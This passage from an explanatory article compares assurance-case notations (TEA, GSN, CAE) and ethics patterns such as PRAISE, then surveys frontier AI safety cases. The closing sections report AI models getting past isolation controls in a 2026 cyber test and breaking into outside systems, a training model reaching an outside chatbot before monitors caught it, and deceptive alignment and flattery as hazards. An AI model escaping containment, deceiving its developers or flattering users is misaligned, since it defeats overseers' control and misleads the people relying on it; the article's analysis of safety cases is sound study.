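That claim is awkward to add in TEA. It cannot go in a strategy, at least under the draft standard. A property claim must be something that evidence can validate, and no test report can show that a gap of 2 points is morally small enough. The author could still enter it as a property claim in the software, but the guide's definition discourages this. The author could also put it in a justification, but nothing can go beneath a justification to support it. In GSN, the author can write it as an ordinary goal and argue for it. TEA's limitation is a real weakness for ethics assurance cases, because people often disagree about the step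 from measurements to a moral conclusion.

### What GSN has that TEA lacks

The answer depends on which of the platform's documents one consults. The data model has room for several GSN features that the guide for users barely mentions:

| GSN feature | *Element Types Guide* | *Assurance Case Model* |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and justifications | Attributes of claims and strategies | Text fields or separate elements |
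| Modules, away goals and contracts | One mention of a "module extension" | Three types of element |
| Challenges to a claim or to evidence | None | One element can be a defeater of another |
| Challenges to a link | None | None |
| Marks for undeveloped and uninstantiated elements | None | None |
| Symbols for repeated, optional and alternative branches | None | None |
| Assurance claim points | None | None |

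The data model also gives every case either a standard or an advanced mode. The standard mode presumably hides some extra features from beginners, although the page does not specify what each mode contains. If so, TEA now differs from GSN more in what a new user sees than in what the software can store. TEA's developers have also brought the tool closer to GSN over time by adding assumptions, justifications and modules to the original five elements.

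The missing features matter when a case grows or someone disputes it. In GSN, a critic who objects that the nurses knew the exercise contained an error can challenge the arrow between the claim and the report. TEA's data model records a defeater by naming the element it challenges, and an arrow is not an element, so the critic would have to challenge P2 or E2 instead.

The lack of a mark for undeveloped elements can also mislead readers. If the nurses' exercise had not yet taken place, P2 would have nothing beneath it. An engineer would notice the gap, but a lay reader might assume that the claim needs no evidence. In GSN, the author would mark P2 with a hollow diamond to show that the branch is unfinished.

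TEA has argument patterns that users can share and adapt, but it has no pattern symbols, so an author has to explain in words which parts to repeat or leave out. A hospital comparing six patient groups would copy the branches by hand. GSN modules can also present different interfaces to different partners, and SCSC suggests using this to protect a supplier's intellectual property. A developer could show a hospital the claims it relies on while keeping the details of the model private.

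### Colour as a code

The colour of a box can represent several different things. In TEA's editor it marks the type of element. In a traffic-light scheme it marks the state of the evidence, with red for missing, amber for partial and green for complete. It can also mark the principle that a claim serves, such as safety or fairness, or the party responsible for the claim. Each scheme can work alone, but they are hard to combine because a box usually has only one fill colour.

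Suppose the developer has finished the test report, while the hospital is only halfway through the nurses' exercise. Suppose also that a project team uses blue for the developer's work and yellow for the hospital's:

| Box | Colour by type (TEA) | Colour by state of evidence | Colour by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, the strategy | Green | None | Blue |
| E1, the finished test report | Orange | Green | Blue |
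| E2, the unfinished exercise | Orange | Amber | Yellow |

A reader who treats the colours in a TEA diagram as traffic lights will misread it. Every strategy is green and every item of evidence is orange, so the reasoning looks approved and the evidence looks doubtful. In the triage case the opposite is closer to the truth, because the figures are solid and a critic would attack the strategy. Colouring by party also conflicts with TEA's scheme, which uses yellow for assumptions, so the hospital's report would look like something nobody had checked.

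Colouring claims by principle is also difficult because one claim can serve several principles. For example, "Staff correct wrong ratings" is relevant to both safety and fairness. If the author gives it the safety colour, a reader who scans for the fairness colour will miss it.

A legend on the diagram would prevent many of these mistakes, provided that the colours stay fixed. TEA's documentation is inconsistent about the colour of the goal, its most important box. On the editor page, the goal is blue and strategies are green, but the TEA Platform's *Exploration*, a beginner's exercise about a recruitment system, refers to "the green goal node". One page may be out of date, or the exercise may use a different palette. Either way, someone who learned from the exercise that the main claim is green could mistake a strategy for it in the editor. The platform also asks users to choose a "colour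 coding" for each new case, but *Platform Basics* does not explain what that colour stands for.

Engineers who move between tools face the same problem. In the diagrams that map GSN and CAE to the OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, green marks concrete elements, the kinds an author can create, as opposed to general categories.

Diagrams that distinguish elements only by colour don't work for some readers. The most common forms of colour blindness make reds and greens hard to tell apart, and a black-and-white printout removes hue for everyone. TEA mostly avoids this problem because it also uses shape, so a strategy is a parallelogram whatever its colour. However, goal claims and property claims are both rectangles, distinguished only by a shade of blue and the identifier (G1 or P1). Assumptions and justifications are both ellipses, one yellow and one purple. GSN labels these shapes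 with an "A" or a "J", which readers can tell apart without colour.

A traffic-light scheme relies more heavily on colour, since a box keeps its shape when the state of its evidence changes. If the fill colour is the only sign of the change, a colour-blind reviewer may not see that a claim has lost its support. Writing "missing", "partial" or "complete" in the box easily solves this. An author can also give each kind of information its own visual feature, such as shape for the type of element, colour for the state of the evidence and a written label for the party. Software that stores these as separate fields could let each reader choose which one to colour.

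### Use in digital mental health

The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* reports an early use of the method. These technologies range from wellness apps to decision support for clinicians and headbands that record brain activity. In 2022 the project team held a series of events with stakeholders and developed two argument patterns with them, one for fairness and one for explainability. The fairness pattern covers bias mitigation, non-exclusion, non-discrimination and equitable impact. The explainability pattern covers transparency and accountability, responsible project governance, informed and autonomous decision-making, and sustainable impact.

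The fairness pattern would have helped the triage developer. The claims about error rates and staff corrections bear on discrimination and perhaps on impact, but nothing in the case addresses exclusion. For instance, the model might be unable to rate patients who arrive without medical records, and comparing error rates among the patients it did rate would not reveal this. The pattern helps by listing topics, and the same list would work equally well in GSN.

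Later projects examined particular systems. In *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) used the platform for two fairness cases, which they present as illustrations of the method. One concerned a tool that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure, and the other CemrgApp, which analyses images of the heart. The Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* describes further case studies with the British Antarctic Survey and a project on digital twins of the heart and circulation.

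The Turing Institute's account of the mental health work lists clearer communication and better project management among the benefits, but gives no measurements of either. It describes the drawbacks in more detail. Building a case requires deliberation and expertise from across a project team, which takes time and can be a barrier in large or scattered organisations. A simpler notation is quicker to learn, but the team still has to agree on what fairness requires of its system and find evidence that the system meets those requirements.

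## How can an ethical claim about an AI system be argued?

Authors can draw an ethical argument with GSN, CAE or the TEA platform, but they must decide for themselves what it should contain. PRAISE (Principles-based Ethics Assurance) is an argument pattern that supplies much of that content. Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid and Marten Kaas of the University of York present it in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. The pattern's main claim, which is broader than fairness, is that using a particular system for its intended purpose in its intended context is ethically acceptable.

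Porter and colleagues call the use of a system ethically acceptable if the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The definition comes from social contract theory, in which philosophers justify rules by what free and equal people would agree to. A use can meet this definition even if some people object to it, because their objections may be unreasonable. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Porter and colleagues consider people reasonable if they look for terms that others with the same aim could also accept, and not just for their own advantage. For example, a pedestrian could reasonably reject a driverless taxi service that endangered them and gave them nothing in return, but a rival firm could not reasonably reject a service merely because it wanted less competition.

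### From four principles to sub-goals

The pattern uses four principles from medical ethics: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not causing unjustified harm) and respect for human autonomy. Public and private bodies published well over 80 sets of AI principles between 2014 and 2019, and these four cover many of the values that recur in them. Porter and colleagues don't claim that only these four would work. Transparency is a fifth, supporting principle.

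An argument that use of an AI system is ethically acceptable can be built from four principles. The main claim rests on justice, which requires that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are shared equitably among everyone affected. Three further claims support the justice claim. The beneficence claim is that the system benefits the groups identified, the non-maleficence claim is that it causes no unjustified harm, and the autonomy claim is that it does not unduly limit people's autonomy.

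Transparency: Supplies the information that all these claims rely on.
```

Only the justice claim supports the main claim directly. A large total benefit is therefore not enough if one group enjoys it while another bears the risks.

To illustrate the pattern, Porter and colleagues imagine a robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The person writing the case starts with beneficence and lists the groups that might gain, which are passengers, other people in the area, workers who build and run the taxis, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. Passengers might get cheaper travel and residents cleaner air. For each benefit, the writer must show that they have correctly identified its kind, likelihood and importance to that group, and that someone will monitor whether it lasts. Likelihood needs empirical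 evidence, because a hoped-for benefit cannot offset a real risk.

The non-maleficence argument has the same layout, with hazards in place of benefits. The groups now include human taxi drivers, who could lose work. Besides collisions, the hazards include stress, cameras that film passers-by, and a vision model that recognises some pedestrians less reliably because its training data under-represented them. Such discrimination is usually classed as an injustice, but Porter and colleagues include it here because dealing with it alongside other hazards is more practical.

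The autonomy argument covers only people in close contact with the system, and makes five claims about them:

- The taxi does not unduly nudge or coerce them.
- It does not deceive or misinform them.
- It responds to the facts that they would want it to respond to. A lone passenger at night might not want it to stop for a drunken stag party.
- They can give informed consent or opt out. Where that is impracticable, a trustworthy regulator may consent for them.
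- They can stop or avoid the taxi if it malfunctions.

The author records each group's benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy in three tables, called matrices in the pattern, and then considers them together in the justice argument. The author must first show that no group has an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing risk without any benefit. Pedestrians might be in that position, or taxi drivers who lose their jobs without compensation. If the developer cannot remove such a combination by changing the system or its use, the working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system.

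The author must also show that the service does not entrench existing inequalities, for instance by leaving low-income residents to travel further for an affordable ride. Finally, specialists and affected people, or their representatives, must agree on the overall distribution through reflective equilibrium, a method Porter and colleagues adapt from the philosopher John Rawls. Participants move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles and practical facts, and propose changes until everyone can accept the result. In the robo-taxi example, they might insist that the council publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if the air gets worse, and that taxi drivers receive retraining.

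Transparency covers both the developers' decisions and the workings of the machine. A remote operator can take control safely only if the taxi reports that bad weather is degrading its sensors, so the claim about stopping the taxi depends on that information. Investigators of a repeated fault may need to know why the developers changed the training data. Porter and colleagues follow the philosopher Paul Grice in saying that information should be sufficient, true, relevant and clearly expressed. They give transparency only a supporting role because it can also do harm, for example when too much detail hides a developer's intentions.

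### PRAISE applied to triage and to a real system

The invented triage case has so far concerned only fairness between two groups of patients. Under PRAISE, the developer would also have to consider everyone else the model affects. The three matrices, combined into one table, might begin like this:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the first group | Shorter waits | Model rates 4.1 per cent of urgent cases non-urgent | Cannot opt out of the model |
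| Patients in the second group | Shorter waits | Model rates 5.6 per cent of urgent cases non-urgent | Cannot opt out of the model |
| Nurses | Less routine sorting | Blame for errors they miss | Pressure to follow the rating |
| Hospital | Lower costs | Legal claims | Not assessed |

In the fairness case, the nurses appeared only as a safeguard against the model's errors. Here they also bear a risk of their own.

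In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) ran into a similar problem when they applied PRAISE to Dora, an automated telephone assistant that Britain's National Health Service uses for routine calls, such as check-ups after cataract surgery. They worked through the pattern in four workshops and found good evidence that patients benefit, including a survey in which 56 per cent gave Dora 9 or 10 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. The benefits to clinicians were less certain. Dora might free them for more demanding work, or it might leave them with only the difficult cases and burn them out sooner. Individual clinicians also had little say over whether to use Dora, but might be blamed for its mistakes.

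Patients who can't speak English are not suitable for a Dora call. But they might still gain from the extra capacity, because the average wait for a follow-up at one clinic fell from six weeks towards a target of three to four after it introduced Dora. The team suggested letting patients choose a human caller and asking hospitals to clarify who is responsible for errors.

Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, the company that makes Dora, and the people whose agreement matters most were largely missing from the workshops. Kaas and colleagues call their results interim because they had yet to involve patient representatives and a wider range of frontline clinicians. The workshops could identify objections that patients might raise, but they could not establish that patients had no reasonable objections.

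### Arguing for one property at a time

A narrower case can examine one property in more depth. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) argue that the diabetes tool mentioned earlier, which predicts high blood pressure, is fair. Their sub-claims cover the whole life of the project, from the make-up of the design team to training clinicians and monitoring the tool in use. The case also considers fairness to clinicians, who would carry an unfair burden if they had to monitor the tool without extra time. Much research on fairness considers only the people who receive a prediction.

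The approach reveals technical choices that a broad ethics case could easily miss. The tool's developers filled gaps in patient records with averages from other patients, and they measured performance with accuracy and Cohen's kappa because their software offered these by default. Both measures describe overall performance without comparing groups of patients. A fairness case would have to justify these choices.

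But a fairness case doesn't have to show that the tool does any good. A useless tool that failed every group equally would pass many comparisons between groups. Separate cases can also leave conflicts between properties unresolved. For example, a hospital may have to collect data that patients would prefer to keep private in order to test a model for ethnic bias. The fairness and privacy teams would disagree about collecting the data, but neither team's case would have to resolve the conflict. PRAISE puts both concerns into one argument.

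### Starting from user requirements

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) start from what users need to trust a system. Their web platform is based on user requirements, evidence that the system meets them, and validation by ethics experts or regulators. They derive the requirements by adapting System Theoretic Process Analysis, which safety engineers use to trace how a system's actions could lead to a loss.

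Zhou and Chen work through transparency in detail. One possible loss is that the system can no longer explain its decisions. A wrong explanation is a hazard that could lead to this loss, and it might arise because the developer chose an unsuitable explanation method. The resulting constraint is that the system must not give wrong explanations. Zhou and Chen turn this constraint into four requirements: the system should display explanations, display a score for how faithful they are, calculate that score on data similar to its real inputs, and document its methods.

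The supplier then answers a checklist and attaches evidence. A validator accepts each answer, which turns the question green, or sends it back with comments, which turns it red. A regulator can also return the case for further work. These requirements are easier to test than PRAISE's claims about equity, but a system can meet them without fulfilling the purpose of the constraint. For example, a system that openly displayed a very low faithfulness score would meet all four and still give wrong explanations.

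Zhou and Chen define AI users as people who rely on the system's output to make decisions. In their example of software that shortlists job applicants, the users are recruiters. Applicants have no category of their own, and Zhou and Chen leave the nearest category, the general public, out of their model of who depends on whom. They do list freedom from gender bias among the requirements, so the case can cover applicants' interests, but somebody else has to raise them. PRAISE would give applicants their own row in each matrix. Zhou and Chen's example also describes the procedure without reporting what it revealed about the software.

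### Who decides what the principles mean?

An ethical argument can be built top-down, where specialists fix its structure and divide up its main claim, or bottom-up, where the people affected also help design the structure. Habli and colleagues cite Burr and Leslie's *Ethical assurance* as a bottom-up alternative to PRAISE. The Alan Turing Institute similarly treats its fairness and explainability patterns as starting points that stakeholders must complete.

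Porter and colleagues call PRAISE a hybrid because they set the template themselves but want affected people to help apply it to each system and revise it if necessary. They also recommend including an independent person, such as an ethicist, so that the most powerful participants don't dominate.

Even so, specialists have made some important moral decisions before anyone else takes part. For example, the template already rules out the view that total benefit matters more than its distribution. A bottom-up process would let people who hold that view contest its exclusion, but the outcome would depend heavily on who attended, and two hospitals might produce cases that nobody could compare. Fixed principles don't fully solve that problem. *From AI Principles to AI Assurance* (Cross, Gutmann and colleagues, 2025) lists reliability and consistency among the main challenges for audits based on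 principles.

Somebody must also decide whose interests count. Porter and colleagues ask whether a case should include the people who mine minerals for the hardware, the workers who label training data, and future generations. A narrow scope keeps the work manageable, but they warn it can become a way of ignoring serious harm. The triage table above, for example, has no row for the people who labelled the past cases.

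### Joining the ethics argument to safety arguments

PRAISE can require a robo-taxi company to control the risk to pedestrians, but it doesn't explain how to show that the taxi brakes in time. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues connects the ethical requirement to the safety evidence by putting PRAISE at the top and safety arguments beneath it.

| Part | What its authors must supply |
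|---|---|
| Ethics argument | An account of who benefits and who bears the remaining risks, with reasons for the trade-offs |
| System safety argument | The hazards of the whole system in its setting, requirements that control them, and evidence that it stays safe inside and outside its intended operating conditions |
| Purpose-specific model argument | Evidence that a model trained for one task meets its share of those requirements, including reasons for the choice of training and test data |
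| General-purpose model argument | Evidence that dangerous capabilities are absent or under control |

One ethics argument may rest on several system arguments, each of which rests on one or more model arguments. Habli and colleagues want readers to be able to trace a risk of harm down to the data and tests for a model.

Their example is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of one drug can injure patients. The original model recommended large changes in 35 per cent of cases, whereas clinicians had made them in 3 per cent of the same cases. The developers added a penalty for large changes and retrained the model, which then recommended them in 8 per cent of cases. They could make this correction because someone had traced the hazard to a specific feature of the model's training.

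The example doesn't continue up to the ethics argument. An overall figure of 8 per cent doesn't show whether the remaining large changes fall mainly on one group of patients, which the justice claim would require someone to check. To connect the levels, the ethics team would have to ask the model's developers for results by group before testing began. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of actual AI systems, but few exist for ethical properties. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024), which covers research from 2003 to 2023, mentions only a few studies on assuring these properties and calls for new patterns.

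### Can the choice of wording settle a moral dispute?

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe fairness as an essentially contested concept, meaning that people hold different theories of what it is. They argue that many disputes that appear to be about how to measure fairness are between these theories. One example is the dispute over COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. *Fair by design* recounts that journalists at ProPublica called COMPAS discriminatory because it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Choosing either measure as the sub-claim for "COMPAS is fair" would therefore mean taking a side in this dispute.

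The same thing can happen with simpler choices. The triage model, which misses 41 and 56 urgent patients per 1,000 in the two groups, passes because the developer's sub-claim limits the difference to 2 percentage points. If the sub-claim had instead required that neither group's miss rate be more than 25 per cent higher than the other's, the model would fail, because 56 is about 37 per cent more than 41. The evidence is the same in both versions, but a board member who saw only one might never realise that the developer had a choice.

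PRAISE avoids setting thresholds too early by using words such as "undue", "unjustified" and "equitable". However, two people can accept the same sub-claim and mean different things by it. In the Dora study, the team found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles, but only by assuming that the limits on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not "undue". Much of the moral argument therefore depended on what "undue" means in healthcare, which the team left open.

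An author can reduce this problem by separating questions that a single sub-claim tends to merge. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) distinguishes whether people agree with an ethical goal, whether a measure captures that goal, and whether an intervention has the claimed effect. In the triage case, the developer could claim separately that urgent patients in both groups should face a similar risk of a wrong rating, that a gap of at most 2 points counts as similar, and that the model meets this limit. Test results bear only on the last claim. The developer would have to defend the other two with moral reasons, and *Measuring the right thing* (2025) points out that even a panel of experts needs some basis for its choice of metric. An author can split up a contested value this way without settling the dispute unfairly only if the moral steps appear as claims that others can challenge.

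### Can a tree show a trade-off?

A GSN argument is a tree that shows which claims support which. It has no way to show a trade-off between branches, where a gain under one sub-goal makes up for a loss under another.

In PRAISE, teams weigh trade-offs in the matrices and in discussion, and the diagram records only the conclusion that the distribution is equitable. The Dora team found, for example, that letting clinicians step into each call would give them more control but would prevent Dora from ringing 80 patients at once. The author could add this trade-off to the diagram as a separate claim, such as "The gain in capacity justifies the loss of control over individual calls", which a critic could then challenge directly.

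The matrices show participants what they have to weigh, but don't make the comparison easier, because the entries have no common unit. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to compare a benefit to patients' health with a benefit to clinicians' skills, and harder still to compare either with a loss of autonomy. They leave the method for weighing them to future work and think that everyone affected should have a say in it.

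### Does the diagram lend authority to a moral judgement?

GSN uses the same rectangle for a moral judgement as for a statement about test results, so readers may assume that both have the same kind of support. Haddon-Cave's complaint about false comfort in complex diagrams concerned engineering claims, which later tests could at least correct, whereas moral claims are seldom corrected in this way. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) also warns that values can become hard to see once people build them into technology. PRAISE is a particular risk because its main claim is about what affected people could reasonably reject, yet a developer could complete a well-formed diagram supporting that claim without speaking to any of them. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page suggests that PRAISE could be a "gold standard", which may encourage readers to trust such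 a diagram too readily.

Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE supports human deliberation and is not an algorithm or a mechanical checklist. They also answer Munn, who argues that ethical principles are meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. They say PRAISE defines its contested terms, connects principles to engineering work such as checks on training data, and fits a trend towards principle-based regulation. Defining "justice" does give critics something specific to dispute. The point about regulation is weaker, because it relies on future rules and PRAISE itself has no means of enforcement.

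Other critics hold that hard ethical cases are unique and that people should judge them by comparison with clearer cases. Porter and colleagues see no conflict with using principles, because applying them takes judgement and such comparisons can inform that judgement.

Porter and colleagues hope people will use PRAISE to deliberate, but a developer could still fill in the boxes alone. The Dora workshops offer some support for deliberation, because the discussion drew attention to risks to clinicians that the team thought it might otherwise have overlooked. Porter and colleagues propose to judge PRAISE partly by whether it reveals issues that other methods would miss. The Dora study can't show whether it does, because no second group discussed the system without the pattern.

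## How are safety claims about frontier AI models argued?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Safety cases for these models usually address a narrower question than PRAISE does, which is whether the model could cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) defines a catastrophe as harm that reaches billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and describes four main ways to argue that a model will not cause one. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would stop it, that the model is trustworthy despite having the ability, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

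### An argument from inability

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, which the UK AI Security Institute presented in November 2024, applies the inability argument to cyberattacks. Developers already tested models for hacking skills, but mostly did not explain what the scores implied about safety. The template uses CAE to make that reasoning explicit.

The developer first lists risk models, each of which describes a way that someone might do harm with the model's help. For each one, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real activity, and decides on the conditions of testing, such as which tools the model may use. The test results go at the bottom. This simplified outline paraphrases the claims and adds a side-claim for each step:

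```
Claim: The model has no capabilities that pose unacceptable cyber risk.
|
+-- Argument: By going through the risk models
    |
    |-- Side-claim: The list of risk models is complete.
    |
    +-- Claim (one for each risk model): The model does not give
        |      anyone enough help to cause this harm.
        |
        +-- Argument: From proxy tasks to real attacks
            |
            |-- Side-claim: A model that fails these tasks could not
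            |               give enough help in a real attack.
            |
            +-- Claim: The model cannot do the proxy tasks.
                |
                +-- Argument: From test results to ability
                    |
                    |-- Side-claim: The tests drew out the model's
                    |               full ability.
                    |
                    +-- Evidence: Test results
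```

Test results support only the lowest claim. The side-claims need other support, such as security experts' judgement that nobody has overlooked a risk model, or a comparison of the proxy tasks with past attacks. The last side-claim is especially hard to support, because a model may fail a test for lack of time or suitable tools.

An inability argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to show that safeguards work or that the model is trustworthy, but it no longer holds once models become capable enough. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's models got past their isolation controls during an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability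 in its safety framework. A developer with such a model can no longer argue inability and must show that its safeguards work or that the model is trustworthy.

### Does the template break the rules of CAE?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to the template's claim C2.2, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The template lists evidence beneath this claim without an argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, consider this a basic error in constructing a safety case.

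CAE's rules on the argument node are less clear-cut. Adelard makes the node optional in straightforward cases, and only Bloomfield and Rushby's strict version always requires it. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise write that evidence in CAE can "lead directly to a claim", although they also define an argument as the link between a claim and a piece of evidence.

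Feakins and colleagues cite work on GSN to support their objection, but GSN solutions always attach directly to goals, including in their own diagram.

The objection is much stronger as a point about reasoning. "No risk of a novel cyberattack" is a sweeping claim about the future, and inferring it from test results takes several steps, so Adelard's exception for straightforward cases hardly applies. The developer could repair the branch by first claiming only that the model failed certain tests under certain conditions, then arguing from those failures to real attacks. The conclusion would also have to be weaker, because no set of tests can show that a risk is zero.

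### Weak hazard analysis

In safety engineering, hazard analysis comes before the safety argument. Engineers list the potential sources of harm, called hazards, and the events through which each could cause harm. They estimate each risk from the likelihood and severity of the harm, remove the hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce the risk. Someone with authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case explains and justifies these decisions.

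Feakins and colleagues think that work on frontier AI does too little of this, because it tends to start from a few dangerous capabilities. Their example is a model trained towards a badly specified goal. Under a definition like Clymer and colleagues', it is unclear whether this flaw is a hazard from the start or only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. A developer may reasonably limit a safety case to catastrophes, as long as the main claim states the limit. But the same flaw can cause both small and large harms, so a developer who looks only for the large ones may miss early warnings.

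A model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons illustrates the alternative. Models learn about these subjects from training data that is too vast to clean completely, so the developer cannot eliminate the hazard. Training the model on people's ratings of its answers reduces the risk, and training it to reason about safety rules before answering reduces it further. Training on ratings can also make a model more likely to flatter its users. The developer would have to decide whether to accept that side effect, and then record its decision.

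This method is hard to apply to catastrophic risks. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. They propose using the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This doesn't solve the problem, because if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its likelihood is worth any cost, and the operator can never stop. Someone still has to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability.

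### Too much attention to deployment

Clymer and colleagues write mainly about decisions to deploy a model, though they note that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. The equivalent decisions for a model include what to leave out of its training data and whether to adopt a design that makes its reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some authors, including Buhl and colleagues, discuss such decisions, but only briefly.

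The July break-in supports this criticism. It happened during an internal test, and the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A safety case that began at deployment would not have covered it.

Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object, noting that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Their objection is less convincing because the two documents could still work well together. A second author with the opposite task would help to correct the bias that Haddon-Cave criticised.

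### The GSN alternative

Feakins and colleagues offer their own argument in GSN, which by 2014 was the notation for the safety cases of about three-quarters of British military aircraft. They use two example hazards. One is CBRN capability, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing different aims. In simplified form, the structure is:

```
Goal: The frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
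|
|-- Hazardous event: CBRN capabilities
|   |
|   |-- Controls during development --> evidence
|   |-- Controls at deployment -------> evidence
|   +-- Controls after deployment ----> evidence
|
+-- Hazardous event: Deceptive alignment
    |
    |-- Controls during development --> evidence
    |-- Controls at deployment -------> evidence
    +-- Controls after deployment ----> evidence
```

A developer who has only tested the finished model would have nothing to put in the two development branches, and a reviewer would see the gap immediately. This makes the structure better than an argument based only on test results.

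The diagram is only an illustration, because its evidence comes from published research rather than from one particular system. A real case would also need a claim that no other hazardous event could lead to a catastrophe. Without one, the diagram implies that these two hazards are the only ones, which is implausible. The cyber template at least includes an explicit claim that its list is complete, which critics can challenge directly.

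### Types of claim, argument and evidence

Feakins and colleagues believe that many established methods will transfer to frontier AI. Lee and colleagues are more doubtful. Engineers design an aircraft component to a specification, whereas developers discover what a model can do after training it. Many models also perform tasks that have no agreed correct answers. An outside supplier may also update a model without telling the organisation that wrote the safety case.

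Their framework, published in January 2026, provides a vocabulary and a set of templates for writing cases in CAE. The table applies its categories to the invented triage model:

| Part of the case | Type | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based | The model treats patient groups fairly |
| Claim | Constraint-based | Error rates never differ by more than 2 points |
| Claim | Capability-based | The model can recognise urgent cases in both groups |
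| Argument | Demonstrative | Tests show that the model meets the limit |
| Argument | Comparative | The model misses fewer urgent patients than nurses working alone |
| Argument | Causal or explanatory | Error rates are similar because the training data covered both groups well |
| Argument | Risk-based | Staff corrections keep the remaining risk low |
| Argument | Normative | A gap of 2 points is morally acceptable |
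| Evidence | Empirical | Test report on past cases |
| Evidence | Mechanistic | Analysis of what happens inside the model when it rates a patient |
| Evidence | Comparative | Ratings by the model and by nurses for the same patients |
| Evidence | Expert-driven | Review of a sample of ratings by senior doctors |
| Evidence | Formal methods | Proof that the software never skips a patient |
| Evidence | Operational or field data | Records from the first month of use |
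| Evidence | Model-based | Simulation of a crowded night shift |

The categories can overlap, so one argument may be both comparative and risk-based. Lee and colleagues also link the categories to forms of reasoning such as deduction, statistical inference and analogy.

Labelling an argument by type helps a reviewer choose the right objection. A comparative argument, for example, depends on its baseline. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare AI systems with people or older systems that nobody formally certified. The triage model could miss fewer urgent patients than the nurses and still miss too many. The normative type is useful for the step from a measurement to a moral conclusion, which TEA had trouble accommodating.

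Lee and colleagues combine the templates into four patterns for recurring problems: capabilities that emerge only in testing, comparisons made without known correct answers, frequent updates, and decisions based on a risk threshold. Their case study concerns a government system that evaluates tenders, so it gives little indication of how well the framework handles catastrophic risks.

### OpenAI's documents of 2026

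On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines that call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

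卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's training safety guidelines in more detail. The documentation must cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

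The dissent report resembles the risk case that Feakins and colleagues dismissed. The plan for pausing runs allows for the fact that support for a safety claim can be overturned. The guidelines also move the safety case from deployment to training, as Feakins and colleagues urged in March.

By 18 November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company reported that it had introduced safety cases. This is consistent with the September document if the current cases are early versions that fall short of the eventual standard. The statement divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

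| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

(Alignment here means that the model itself behaves as its developers intend.)

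Neither document appears to use GSN, CAE or any other notation. Both mainly describe safeguards and procedures, so a reader has to reconstruct the argument connecting them to a safety claim. For example, to support the claim that it can quickly stop a model that escapes containment, OpenAI reports that a central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot, the monitoring system took up to 15 minutes to detect it. A person began to investigate 3 minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours.

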